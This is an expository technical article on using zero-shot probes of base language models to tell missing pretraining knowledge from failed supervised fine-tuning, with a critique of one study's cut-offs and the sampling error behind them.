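# Zero-shot tests of what a base model knows, and how they separate missing knowledge from failed fine-tuning

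## Why a model can fail to learn its own training data

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the first stage of building a model, developers run it over a very large body of text and adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that actually follows becomes more probable. The model learns facts as a by-product. For example, after many sentences about France, it assigns "Paris" a high probability as the continuation of "The capital of France is". The result of pretraining is a base model, which continues text but has not been trained as an assistant.

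Next, in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect training items, each a prompt with its desired answer, and train the model further on them. For a prompt q and a desired answer with tokens a₁, a₂, …, training lowers the loss −Σ log P(aₜ | q, a₁ … aₜ₋₁), which is zero only when the model gives every token of the answer a probability of 1. Training usually runs for several passes through the data, called epochs, and has converged when the loss stops falling.

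Pretraining and fine-tuning are less distinct than they used to be. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every step in building a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The base models were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, then trained on 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text they can handle. The midtraining data deliberately include instructions and reasoning traces, so a base model like this has already been trained on many questions with their answers before fine-tuning begins.

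Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, tested fine-tuned Qwen, LLaMA and OLMo 2 models on their own training items after the loss had converged. The models consistently got some items wrong, about 15 percent on average, and the failures persisted when training was repeated with a different random seed. A converged loss can hide these unlearned items because it is an average over all the tokens of all the items. In the answer "The capital of Toledo District is Punta Gorda", most of the tokens are easy to predict from the question, and only the last few carry the fact.

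In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on short factual questions. After 50 epochs, it answered every training item correctly, including items whose facts it had seemed to lack. But it learned those items much more slowly than the rest, and as it learned them, it made more mistakes on other questions that it could have answered from what it already knew. An item that stays unlearned after an ordinary training run might well be learned in a very long one, though the model might then make more of these mistakes.

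### Missing knowledge and failed updates

One training item in the data of Gekhman and colleagues pairs the prompt "What is the capital of Toledo District?" with the desired answer "Punta Gorda". Toledo is a district of Belize, and a fine-tuned model might still answer "Belmopan", the national capital.

One explanation is missing knowledge, meaning that the base model did not know the fact. Toledo is a small, thinly populated district, and the pretraining text may have mentioned its capital too rarely for the model to learn it. Fine-tuning then had to teach the fact from scratch, with a handful of exposures to one sentence. The other explanation is a failed update, meaning that something went wrong during fine-tuning. Perhaps the item appeared early and later items overwrote it, a second item gave a different capital, or the run was too short. A failed update can also damage a fact that the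 base model knew.

Xue and colleagues divide the causes more finely, into five, and try a remedy for each. Their scheme applies to the Toledo item as follows.

| Cause | What it would mean for the Toledo item | Remedy tried by Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | The base model does not link Toledo District with Punta Gorda | Continued pretraining on text that supplies the missing facts, then fine-tuning again |
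| Conflict with the base model | The base model strongly prefers "Belmopan" | Continued pretraining on verified text about the disputed fact |
| Conflict within the training data | Another item names a different capital | Removing the wrong item; if both are valid, keeping them in separate training batches |
| Forgetting caused by order | Later items overwrite this one | Shuffling the data and giving extra weight to the subset that has slipped |
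| Too little training | The run ends before a rare item has had enough exposure | Adding epochs until the loss on held-out data begins to rise |

The last three rows are failed updates, which a developer can treat by changing the data, their order or the length of training. The first row is missing knowledge, which requires new text. Reshuffling the data cannot supply a fact the model never had, and Xue and colleagues found that extra epochs brought only marginal gains where knowledge was missing. A developer who gathers documents about Belize for a model that already had the fact runs an unnecessary second round of pretraining and may leave the real fault in the fine-tuning data.

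The second row, a confident wrong belief, is hard to distinguish from a knowledge gap from outside, because in both cases the base model doesn't produce the right answer. Xue and colleagues treat both with more text, but they count the wrong belief as a separate cause because it resists the new training. The two explanations are best read as ends of a range, with some items in between.

To tell the explanations apart, one can ask the base model the item's question, which is called a zero-shot probe. If the base model reliably answers "Punta Gorda", the fact was there before fine-tuning, so the fault must lie in the training. If it does not, the fact may have been missing, but a base model can also fail a question for reasons unrelated to what its parameters hold, including how the tester asks it.

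### Putting a question to a base model

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, defined *zero-shot* and *few-shot* for prompts, though *zero-shot* was already in use in machine learning. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction or question. A few-shot prompt puts solved examples first, a few dozen in that paper and now more often four or five. For the Toledo item, the examples might be "What is the capital of Bavaria? Munich" and three more pairs like it. Unlike fine-tuning, neither kind of prompt changes the model's parameters.

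Evaluators usually give base models few-shot prompts, as Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) note in *OLMES*, their proposed evaluation standard. A base model continues text, and a bare question has many natural continuations, such as another question or a forum user's complaint. Solved examples show which continuation the tester wants. GPT-3 did much worse without them on question answering and reading comprehension, and *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) gives one likely reason, that prompts without examples don't resemble the pretraining text. Gekhman and colleagues used four examples per prompt because they found that four were enough to get answers in the right format. A zero-shot score therefore depends on both whether the base model knows the fact and whether it treats the prompt as a request for a short answer. Midtraining on instructions, as in Olmo 3, probably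 makes the second less of a problem, though how much will vary by model.

The tester must also decide how to turn probabilities into an answer. A greedy answer takes the most probable token at every step. A sampled answer draws each token at random, using probabilities adjusted by a setting called the temperature, T. The model's raw score for each token is divided by T before it is converted to a probability, so a low T makes the leading candidates more likely and a high T makes the others more likely. Greedy answers correspond to T = 0. Repeating a prompt produces the same greedy answer, so repetition is useful only if the tester samples or changes the prompt.

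Gekhman and colleagues asked PaLM 2-S the Toledo question many times, with different solved examples in the prompt each time. The model's greedy answer was sometimes "Belmopan" and sometimes "Punta Gorda". The researchers place such facts in the second highest of four grades of knowledge. Presumably the two names had similar probabilities, and the examples, which had nothing to do with Belize, determined which name ranked first. A tester who tried only one prompt would have recorded the fact as either known or unknown, depending on the examples in that prompt.

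When a model answers in its own words, someone has to judge whether an answer like "Punta Gorda Town" counts as correct. Gekhman and colleagues required an exact match with the reference answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, instead give a second model the reference answer and have it judge whether the first model's answer matches.

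Multiple choice avoids the problem of grading. Gu and colleagues describe two methods. In the first, the prompt lists the options with letters and the model picks a letter. In the second, the prompt doesn't list the options. The tester inserts each one in turn after "Answer:" and compares the probabilities P(a | q) that the model assigns to them. This puts long answers at a disadvantage, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. Testers therefore usually divide the log-probability by the answer's length, or compare P(a | q) with the answer's probability without the question. The choice of method can change the score substantially. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, published scores for the base model Llama 3 8B are 78.6 percent with the first method and 60.2 percent with the second, both with 25 examples in the prompt.

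A model can also answer multiple-choice questions correctly without knowing the answer. With four options, blind guessing is right a quarter of the time, and the options may contain cues to the correct one. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39 percent on MMLU, a widely used exam with four options, and 41 percent on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and a chance score of 10 percent. That model was trained specifically to spot such cues, and a model under an ordinary test may not use them. But on a set of hard mathematics problems, where a rule-based program could check free answers, multiple-choice results agreed poorly with the checked ones. In 85 percent of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but could not solve the problem without the options. Such errors are dangerous in a test for missing knowledge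 because they make a model appear to know things it doesn't. If "Punta Gorda" is listed with three towns in other countries, a model that knows only that Toledo is in Belize will pick it.

The simplest summary of repeated answers to one question is the pass rate, c/n, where c is the number of correct answers and n is the total. It is easy to confuse with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) made pass@k standard for programming tasks in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They estimate it for each problem by drawing n answers, with n at least k, and computing 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong.

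Pass rate and pass@k can differ widely. Chen and colleagues give an example of a problem that their model solved with a pass rate of 0.005. In 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 percent. Over their set of 164 problems, the model solved 28.8 percent with one attempt each and 70.2 percent with 100 attempts each. Pass@k is the right measure for a programmer who can run the code and discard the failures. In a test of knowledge, it can overstate what a model knows, since a model that lists Belizean towns at random will eventually name Punta Gorda. If five answers to the Toledo question are "Belmopan" four times and "Punta Gorda" once, the pass rate is 0.2, while pass@5 computed from the same answers is 1. Xue and colleagues use "pass@N" to mean the pass rate, so a reader who assumes the usual meaning will misread their figures.

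### Fill-in-the-blank tests and the lower bound

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, a test of what models know without any fine-tuning. It consists of sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", each based on a fact made up of a subject, a relation and an object. A model counted as knowing a fact if it could fill in the object correctly. The best model tested, BERT-large, ranked the right word first for 32.3 percent of the facts in the largest part of the test, which covered 41 relations, and in its top ten for around 60 percent.

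Each relation had one hand-written template. Petroni and colleagues saw that another wording did better for some relations and worse for others, and concluded that they were measuring a lower bound on what the models knew. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested alternative wordings in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* They took some from Wikipedia sentences that mention both subject and object, and made others by translating a template into German and back. BERT's first choice for "DirectX is developed by ___" was Intel, but for "___ released the DirectX" it was the correct answer, Microsoft. Accuracy for the smaller BERT-base model rose from 31.1 percent with the hand-written templates to 34.1 percent with the best single wording per relation and 39.6 percent with a weighted combination of wordings. The model's parameters were the same throughout, so the original templates had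 missed facts that it could produce.

Jiang and colleagues counted a fact as known if any of their wordings elicited it, which gave a figure of about 50 percent. This count resembles pass@k, with wordings in place of samples, and has the same weakness, since a model with forty attempts has forty chances to guess correctly. Even with one attempt, always naming the most common object for a relation scored 22 percent. For native languages, for example, more than half of the right answers were French. Petroni and colleagues added that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together without understanding them. The lower bound therefore assumes that correct answers come from knowledge rather than good guesses. This assumption is fairly safe where guessing is hard, as when a free answer requires the name of a small town.

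By 2021 it was widely accepted that these tests give only a lower bound on what a model knows; *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) states this in passing and credits both groups. The fill-in-the-blank format can also underestimate today's models, as *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) points out, because they work from left to right and cannot use the words after a gap, as BERT can. Newer tests ask ordinary questions instead, but the results still depend on wording. A base model that answers "Belmopan" to one bare question about Toledo District has failed under one wording, with no examples to show what kind of answer the tester wanted.

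## The incomplete-learning test and its cut-offs

Xue and colleagues use the term "incomplete learning phenomenon" for cases where a model has still not learned some items after its training has converged. They find the items that the fine-tuned model gets wrong, test what the base model knew about them, and assign them to causes. Their study appeared as a preprint in April 2026 and in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference that July. For the ACL version, they added references and reworded parts of the results, but kept the procedure, the formulas, the cut-offs and the share of each cause.

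### Finding the unlearned items

Answers in fine-tuning data range from a single word to several sentences, so they are hard to grade by one rule. Xue and colleagues therefore rewrite every training item as a multiple-choice question, with the original answer as the correct option and several plausible wrong options, known as distractors. In their example question about what deep learning is, the correct option is "a machine learning method based on neural networks". The distractors are a rule-based system, a reinforcement learning method and a traditional statistical method. For the Toledo item, the options might be Punta Gorda, Belmopan, Dangriga and San Ignacio, all towns in Belize. The researchers use the rewritten questions only for testing and still train on the original answers.

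The test format therefore differs from the training format. A fine-tuned model might reproduce the sentence about Punta Gorda word for word when given the original prompt, yet choose the wrong letter from a list. It might also choose correctly by elimination. The test can't detect a model's strong preference for "Belmopan" unless Belmopan is one of the distractors. Xue and colleagues require only that distractors be semantically plausible, and do not describe how they wrote them.

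Once the training loss has converged, the fine-tuned model answers the whole training set in this form. Its accuracy over N items is

Acc = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[argmaxₖ ŷᵢ,ₖ = yᵢ],

where ŷᵢ,ₖ is the probability that the model gives to option k of item i, yᵢ is the correct option, and the bracket counts 1 if the most probable option is the correct one and 0 otherwise. This figure describes the training set as a whole. To judge single items, Xue and colleagues sample five answers to each and compute the pass rate.

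They also record the best-of-five answer, which is the one of the five that the model gave with the highest confidence. They describe it as an upper-bound estimate of the model's ability, but it can score below the pass rate. If the model picks Belmopan four times with high confidence and the correct answer, Punta Gorda, once with low confidence, the pass rate is 0.2, but the best-of-five answer is Belmopan, which scores zero. With lettered options, the best-of-five answer will usually be the greedy answer, since the most probable option is also the most likely to appear in five draws.

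An item counts as unlearned if its pass rate over five samples is below 0.2, which means the model chose a wrong option all five times. An item with one correct answer in five counts as learned. The "unlearned" label therefore excludes partly learned items, and a developer who wants to know how much of the training set the model answers reliably would need a different cut-off.

By this rule, an average of 15.3 percent of training items, plus or minus 2.1, remained unlearned across ten datasets. The margin could describe the spread between datasets, models or repeated runs. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies the ACL paper, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) answered "no" when asked whether they report statistics such as error bars and make clear whether figures are means or come from a single run. They also don't name the ten datasets where they give the average. Their appendices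 describe nineteen, which include medical exam questions, film reviews to label as positive or negative, and news articles to summarize. Checking whether a base model knew the underlying fact makes sense for an exam question, but there may be no such fact to check for a news summary.

Xue and colleagues rank the unlearned items by how consistent the errors are and diagnose only the top 1,000. One of their datasets, the medical question set MedQA, has 12,873 items, so at the average rate it alone would contain almost 2,000 unlearned ones. Ranking by consistency probably favors wrong beliefs over missing knowledge, because a model with no idea of the answer will tend to spread its choices over the options and get some right by luck, whereas a model with a firm wrong belief will make the same error every time.

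### The zero-shot probe

For each of these items, Xue and colleagues go back to the base model and test whether it can answer in a zero-shot setting. They define an indicator of whether the knowledge exists:

P_exist(x) = 1 if Acc(M_base(x)) > 0.8, and 0 otherwise.

Here x is the item and M_base(x) is the base model's answers to it. Accuracy on a single item only makes sense as a pass rate over repeated answers, but the paper doesn't give the number of samples for this step. With five samples, as in the search for unlearned items, "above 0.8" would require all five to be correct. With ten, it would require at least nine. The paper also doesn't give the prompt format, which was probably multiple choice, because a related test of the base model uses multiple-choice questions from the same data.

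The cut-off is deliberately high, which makes a positive result fairly convincing, since a model guessing among four options gets five out of five only about once in a thousand tries. But any score of 0.8 or below is counted as zero. A base model that picks Punta Gorda seven times in ten gets P_exist = 0, and so does one that never picks it. Xue and colleagues read the zero as a sign that the knowledge is absent, but strictly it shows only that the base model did not answer reliably. Sampling error can also put a model on the wrong side of any such cut-off when its true score is close to it.

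### How far fine-tuning moved the answers

The probe looks at the base model alone. To compare it with the fine-tuned model, Xue and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

D_JS(P_base ‖ P_SFT) = ½ D_KL(P_base ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(P_SFT ‖ M), with M = ½(P_base + P_SFT).

P_base and P_SFT are the probabilities that the base and fine-tuned models give to the possible answers, and M is their average. D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₐ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)), summed over the answers a. It grows as P gives more probability to answers that Q makes improbable, and it can become infinite if Q gives an answer zero probability. Comparing both models with their average avoids this. The result ranges from zero, when the two models have identical probabilities, to a maximum of about 0.69 with natural logarithms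 or 1 with base-2 logarithms.

Items above the study's cut-off of 0.3 count as conflicts between the training data and the base model. The three invented cases below illustrate the measure for the Toledo item, which has four options. In each case, the other two towns share the remaining probability equally.

| What fine-tuning did | Base model | Fine-tuned model | D_JS, natural log | D_JS, base 2 |
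|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely moved a wrong belief | Belmopan 0.90, Punta Gorda 0.05 | Belmopan 0.85, Punta Gorda 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Replaced one wrong answer with another | Belmopan 0.70, Dangriga 0.10 | Belmopan 0.10, Dangriga 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Replaced the right answer with a wrong one | Punta Gorda 0.90, Belmopan 0.05 | Punta Gorda 0.05, Belmopan 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.67 |

The middle case falls below the cut-off with natural logarithms and above it with base 2, and the paper does not specify which it uses. A more serious problem is that the cut-off doesn't fit the conflict Xue and colleagues describe, in which a confident error in the base model resists correction during fine-tuning. That is the first case, where the divergence is close to zero because the answer hardly changed. The divergence is largest in the last case, where the base model had the right answer and lost it during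 fine-tuning. Among unlearned items, a cut-off of 0.3 would therefore pick out lost knowledge more readily than errors that survived fine-tuning. The cut-off would make more sense if P_SFT stood for the answers in the training data, because a high value would then mean that the base model disagreed with the data. But the paper defines the measure as a comparison of the base and fine-tuned models.

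Elsewhere in the paper, Xue and colleagues give a different test for the same cause that better matches their account. They put the multiple-choice question to the base model and flag a conflict if P(y | x) > T and y ≠ y_SFT, meaning that the base model's preferred answer y has a probability above a threshold T and differs from the training answer. They say T is predefined but don't give its value. A base model that gives Belmopan a probability of 0.90 would meet this test at any plausible T, regardless of the effect of later fine-tuning.

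### A stricter test for blind knowledge

To supply missing knowledge, a developer must first work out which facts are missing. A training item is often too large a unit for this, because an answer about a drug, for example, may contain several facts when the base model lacks only one. Xue and colleagues therefore break unlearned items into single facts with Stanford's OpenIE, a program that extracts subject-relation-object statements from sentences. The Toledo item would yield something like (Toledo District, has capital, Punta Gorda). This method finds only facts stated in the item, so if a medical answer depends on unstated background knowledge, the method can't identify that knowledge as missing.

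They then test each fact k on the base model and call it "blind" knowledge if it meets two conditions:

K_blind = {k : pass@10(k) < 0.2 and BoN-5 Acc(k) < 0.1}.

They again use pass@10 to mean the pass rate, here over ten samples, so the first condition allows at most one correct answer in ten. Under the usual meaning of pass@10, the same cut-off would require a pass rate below roughly 0.022, which is about nine times stricter. BoN-5 Acc is the accuracy of the best-of-five answer. With a single batch of five, the second condition requires that answer to be wrong. If they repeated the batches, it would have to be right less than one time in ten. The two conditions are meant to exclude facts that the base model misses only because sampling is random.

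Facts in the wide range between the two cut-offs are neither known nor blind. If the base model gives the right capital in half of its answers, it fails the 0.8 test, so P_exist is 0, but it is well above the 0.2 limit for blindness. PaLM 2-S was in roughly this position on the Toledo question when Gekhman and colleagues varied the examples in the prompt. New documents about Belize may not help with such a fact, because the model already produces it some of the time. Xue and colleagues use the blind test to choose which facts to gather documents for, but they use the looser P_exist to count items with missing knowledge.

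### Five causes and their shares

Xue and colleagues report how the unlearned items divide among the five causes. The table lists the criteria from their appendix beside the method the main text describes for detecting each cause.

| Cause | Criterion | Method of detection | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | P_exist = 0 and a wrong prediction | Zero-shot probe, then the blind test on extracted facts | 18.7% |
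| Conflict with the base model | D_JS > 0.3 | High confidence of the base model in a wrong option | 13.2% |
| Conflict within the training data | A wrong answer, or several positions on one question | A search for items with similar meaning, which GPT and DeepSeek models then judge | 14.1% |
| Forgetting caused by order | The model has forgotten earlier training data | Reversing the order of the datasets and tracking accuracy on each | 17.4% |
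| Too little training | The model has not fully learned the data | Checking whether extra epochs help | 14.6% |

The shares add up to 78 percent. Xue and colleagues do not account for the other 22 percent, which may be items that fitted none of the tests. They also do not say which set of items the shares refer to. Only about 15 percent of the training set was unlearned, so the shares cannot refer to the whole set and presumably refer to the unlearned items or to the 1,000 worst. If the 1,000 worst are typical of the unlearned items, missing knowledge would explain why about 3 percent of all training items went unlearned.

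Only the top two rows have numerical criteria. For the third, the main text compares the similarity of two items with a cut-off X but gives no value for X either. The criteria in the last two rows describe an outcome, and "not fully learned" is true of every unlearned item by definition. Reversing the order of the datasets can show that whichever comes early suffers, but not which items the later ones overwrote. Xue and colleagues treat the remedies as experiments that confirm the causes, so an item that recovers after shuffling would have been unlearned because of the order. But they report the results as average scores, which can't show whether the items that recovered were the ones assigned to that cause.

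Taken at face value, the shares are still a reason not to blame the base model by default. The three training faults together make up 46.1 percent of the total, while missing knowledge makes up 18.7 percent. Even if the whole unexplained remainder were missing knowledge, that share would rise to about 41 percent.

In a separate analysis, Xue and colleagues looked for missing knowledge in the pretraining text, without querying the model. They compared 35,000 training items with Dolma, the open text collection they give as OLMo 2's pretraining data. For each dataset, they retrieved the 100,000 passages closest to its topics, selected those most similar in meaning to each item, and had a GPT model judge whether the fact was present. The fact was absent for 19.3 percent of items overall and 27.4 percent of professional knowledge items. For another 14.5 percent of items overall, the passages contained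 the relevant information but contradicted the item.

These rates resemble the shares for the first two causes, but they are percentages of all the training items examined, learned or not. Facts were absent from the pretraining text for 19.3 percent of items, but only 15.3 percent of items stayed unlearned. If both figures apply to the same data, fine-tuning must have taught the model many facts that its pretraining text lacked, as happened when PaLM 2-S eventually learned the unfamiliar facts in the study by Gekhman and colleagues. The retrieval step may also have missed passages that stated a fact in unusual words, which would make the 19.3 percent too high.

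The comparison could have served as a check on the zero-shot probe by counting how many of the facts in items with P_exist = 0 are absent from Dolma. If most of those facts were in Dolma, either the model never absorbed them or the probe failed to bring them out. But Xue and colleagues give rates only for groups of datasets, so the two measures cannot be matched item by item.

### Why the order of the tests matters

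According to Xue and colleagues, each unlearned item goes through the diagnostic tests in sequence, starting with the one for missing knowledge. This order can misclassify confident errors. A base model that gives Belmopan a probability of 0.90 will almost never pick Punta Gorda, so its accuracy is far below 0.8 and P_exist is 0. If the procedure stops at the first match, it labels the item as missing knowledge and never tests it for conflict.

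The stricter test does not help, because a base model that almost always answers "Belmopan" also meets both conditions for blindness. With four options, it would meet them more reliably than a model with no knowledge of the answer, which would guess correctly about a quarter of the time.

Xue and colleagues draw a grid that suggests a different logic. It classifies the base model's knowledge as known or unknown, and as true or false. They label conflict with the training data as known and missing knowledge as unknown. On this view, "Belmopan" is false knowledge. The 0.8 test cannot represent that category because it records only whether the answer was right.

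The simplest fix is to test for confident error first. If the base model strongly prefers one wrong option, the item is a conflict. If it spreads its probability over several options, missing knowledge is more likely. A 13.2 percent share for conflict implies that Xue and colleagues did separate the two, perhaps by letting a later test override an earlier one. Without knowing the rule, a reader can't tell how many of the items classed as missing knowledge are really wrong beliefs. The remedy in both cases is more text. To fill a gap, the text has to mention the capital of Toledo District, but to correct a wrong belief, it has to outweigh whatever made "Belmopan" probable.

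### Right or wrong, before and after

A simpler classification underlies the five causes and depends only on whether each model answers correctly. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) set it out for benchmark questions in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They compared models before and after further training, in almost 30 combinations of model and training method, and sorted every question into one of four cells. The table below applies this classification to training items.

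| | Fine-tuned model right | Fine-tuned model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model right** | Retained | Lost: a failed update that damaged or masked a known fact |
| **Base model wrong** | Learned, or brought out by training | Not acquired: missing knowledge, a wrong belief, or training that never took hold |

Harmon and colleagues call the cells retention, forgetting, backward transfer (wrong before, right after) and non-acquisition. They sort each question individually because an overall score can hide large changes. A model that loses ten facts and gains ten others has the same accuracy as before, even though remembering one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

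Guessing can also move a question from one cell to another. On a question with k options, a model that guesses is wrong k − 1 times for every time it is right, so a model with overall accuracy a gets about (1 − a)/(k − 1) of all questions right by luck. Harmon and colleagues multiply this share before training by the error rate after training to estimate how many questions would go from right to wrong by chance, then subtract the result from the observed proportion. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80 to 70 percent, and 10 percent of questions go from right to wrong. The lucky share is 0.2/3, or 6.7 percent, and multiplying it by the later error rate of 0.3 gives 2 percent, which leaves 8 percent as real forgetting. Harmon and colleagues give about 6 percent in their own version of this example, which does not follow from their formula. The correction is probably too small,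 because a model that guessed at a question before training is more likely than average to still be guessing at it afterward.

The correction applies to totals, so it cannot identify which items were answered correctly by luck. Xue and colleagues instead reduce the effect of luck by using repeated answers and strict cut-offs. An item counts as known only if it scores above 0.8 and as unlearned only if it scores below 0.2, so its score must fall by more than 0.6 to change from known to unlearned.

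All their unlearned items belong in the right-hand column of the table, and the zero-shot probe determines each item's row. This partly conflicts with their claim that incomplete learning is distinct from catastrophic forgetting, which they define as the loss of previously acquired capabilities. The distinction holds for items in the bottom row, where the base model did not have the answer. But the base model reliably answered the items in the top row, and the fine-tuned model never gets them right, which is a loss by their own definition. The usual examples of catastrophic forgetting concern abilities that the new training data left out, whereas here the model loses answers that the training was supposed to reinforce.

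The number of items in the top row again depends on the order of the tests. If every item with P_exist = 0 was assigned to missing knowledge at the first step, then the base model knew all the items attributed to conflicting data, order and too little training. These make up 46.1 percent of the unlearned items and about 7 percent of the whole training set. That much damage would be surprising, because training raises the probability of exactly these answers. Too little training would also be a strange explanation for errors on facts the model already knew. More likely, many of these items also failed the probe, and Xue and colleagues attributed them to a training fault on other grounds. A count of unlearned items by P_exist would show whether this is right, but the paper doesn't include one.

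Even a clear change from right to wrong is weaker evidence of lost knowledge than it looks. Harmon and colleagues caution that the model may still have the knowledge but fail to bring it out, and that changes from wrong to right often come from easier access to old knowledge. They saw such a failure in models further pretrained on code. When asked a simple question about an American president, such a model might follow its reply with lines of code, which often contained answers too, so the grader had trouble finding the intended one. A few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. For the same reason, they gave base models a few-shot prompt to teach the answer format, whereas Xue and colleagues used a zero-shot prompt. A base model that fails only because of the format is wrongly placed in the bottom row, and a fact that fine-tuning damaged then looks like one the model never knew.

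The bottom right cell has a further ambiguity, because the table compares only the start and the end of training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tracked answers to benchmark questions across checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. Answers often switched between right and wrong from one checkpoint to the next. On average, up to 25 percent of a benchmark's questions had a correct answer at some checkpoint and a wrong one at the end. A model could also learn a training item and then forget it. For example, the base model might not know the capital of Toledo District, learn it in the first epoch and forget it in the third. The zero-shot probe would correctly show that the base model lacked this fact, but the item would be unlearned at the end because the model forgot it during training. Asking the question at each checkpoint would distinguish this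 item from one that the model never learned.

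## How far the cut-offs can be trusted on a single item

If a tester could ask a base model for the capital of Toledo District, with four lettered options, an unlimited number of times, the fraction of correct answers would settle at some value p, the model's true pass rate on that prompt. In practice, the tester draws only n answers, and the number of correct ones, c, varies by chance. If the draws are independent, the probability of exactly c correct answers is C(n, c) pᶜ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶜ.

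If a base model's true probability of picking Punta Gorda is 0.9 (an invented figure), it has a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of giving the five correct answers required in a five-sample test. In a ten-sample test, where nine correct answers are enough, the chance rises to 74 percent (10 × 0.9⁹ × 0.1 + 0.9¹⁰). The model would therefore get P_exist = 0 in 41 percent of five-sample tests and 26 percent of ten-sample tests. The number of samples behind the published results is unknown, so their error rate is unknown too.

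The next table repeats the calculation for other invented rates. The second and third columns give the chance that P_exist is 1. The fourth treats the rate as the fine-tuned model's and gives the chance that an item counts as unlearned. The last gives the chance of meeting the first condition for blind knowledge.

| Invented true rate | Above 0.8 with 5 samples | Above 0.8 with 10 samples | None of 5 correct | At most 1 of 10 correct |
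|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77% | 91% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 74% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 17% | 15% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 0.50 | 3% | 1% | 3% | 1% |
| 0.25 (pure guessing) | 0.1% | under 0.1% | 24% | 24% |
| 0.05 (a firm wrong answer) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 77% | 91% |

With small samples, models that know the answer well often fail the upper cut-off, while models that don't know it almost never pass, so the probe overestimates how much knowledge is missing. Forty samples would largely fix this. A model with a true rate of 0.9 would then pass 96 percent of the time, and one with a true rate of 0.7 would pass less than 6 percent of the time.

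Guessing causes a different error at the lower cut-off. A fine-tuned model with no idea of the capital has a 24 percent chance (0.75⁵) of getting none of five right. The other 76 percent of the time, at least one lucky guess raises the pass rate to 0.2 or more, and the item is not labelled "unlearned". An item with a firm wrong answer is much more likely to receive the label. Xue and colleagues report that the items they flagged were stable across sampling runs, which also suggests firm wrong answers, because a second run would flag a guessed item again only 24 percent of the time. The 15.3 percent of items they count as unlearned probably leaves out many on which the model was guessing.

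The two tests for missing knowledge give different results most often for a base model that is right half the time. Over ten answers, such a model's score falls between the two cut-offs 98 percent of the time.

### Many items, few samples

Errors on single items partly average out over a large dataset. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a study of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) drew eight answers to each question. When they resampled these answers, the fraction of facts with more than half the answers correct varied by less than one percentage point. But eight answers are still few for any one fact. Calderon and colleagues note that eight samples can't detect changes in a fact's true rate of correct answers when that rate stays below about 0.1, because such facts often produce no correct answer at all. At a true rate of 0.1, all eight answers are wrong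 43 percent of the time.

Averaging also does not correct a cut-off that is too strict for the sample size. If a base model had a true rate of 0.9 on every item in a large training set, a five-sample test would class about 41 percent of the items as missing knowledge. A second test would give almost the same percentage, but for different items.

With lettered options, the tester can avoid most of this uncertainty. Calderon and colleagues sample because their answers can run to several tokens and because most commercial models don't provide token probabilities. A one-letter answer from an open model such as OLMo 2 has neither problem, so the tester can read the probability of each letter directly. At a temperature of 1, the probability of the correct letter is the true pass rate. Xue and colleagues could have judged single items this way instead of sampling.

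The temperature can change the result. Suppose that at T = 1 the base model gives Punta Gorda a probability of 0.7 and the other three towns 0.1 each. Halving the temperature squares the probabilities before they are rescaled to add up to 1, so Punta Gorda's probability rises to 0.49/0.52, or about 0.94. This model would usually fail the 0.8 test at T = 1 and usually pass it at T = 0.5. Xue and colleagues don't give a temperature for the probe.

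### What zero correct answers can rule out

When every answer is wrong, the most useful figure is the highest true rate of correct answers that could plausibly have produced that result. If the true rate is p, the chance of n wrong answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95 percent upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

| Result | 95% upper limit on the true rate |
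|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 45% |
| 0 of 10 | 26% |
| 0 of 128 | 2.3% |
| 0 of 1,000 | 0.3% |

A model that picks Punta Gorda almost half the time could still plausibly get five out of five wrong. With four options, blind guessing is right 25 percent of the time, so even ten wrong answers in a row don't quite rule it out at the 0.05 level. Eleven do, since 0.75¹¹ is 0.042. These limits apply to a single item, and a long list will contain exceptions. If a model guessed on 1,000 such items, it would get all ten answers wrong on about 56 of them.

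Taking more samples lowers the limit only for the prompt tested. A thousand wrong answers to one bare question show that the question almost never elicits the fact, but another wording might elicit it more often. Gekhman and colleagues varied the worked examples in their prompts for this reason.

### The unit of the divergence

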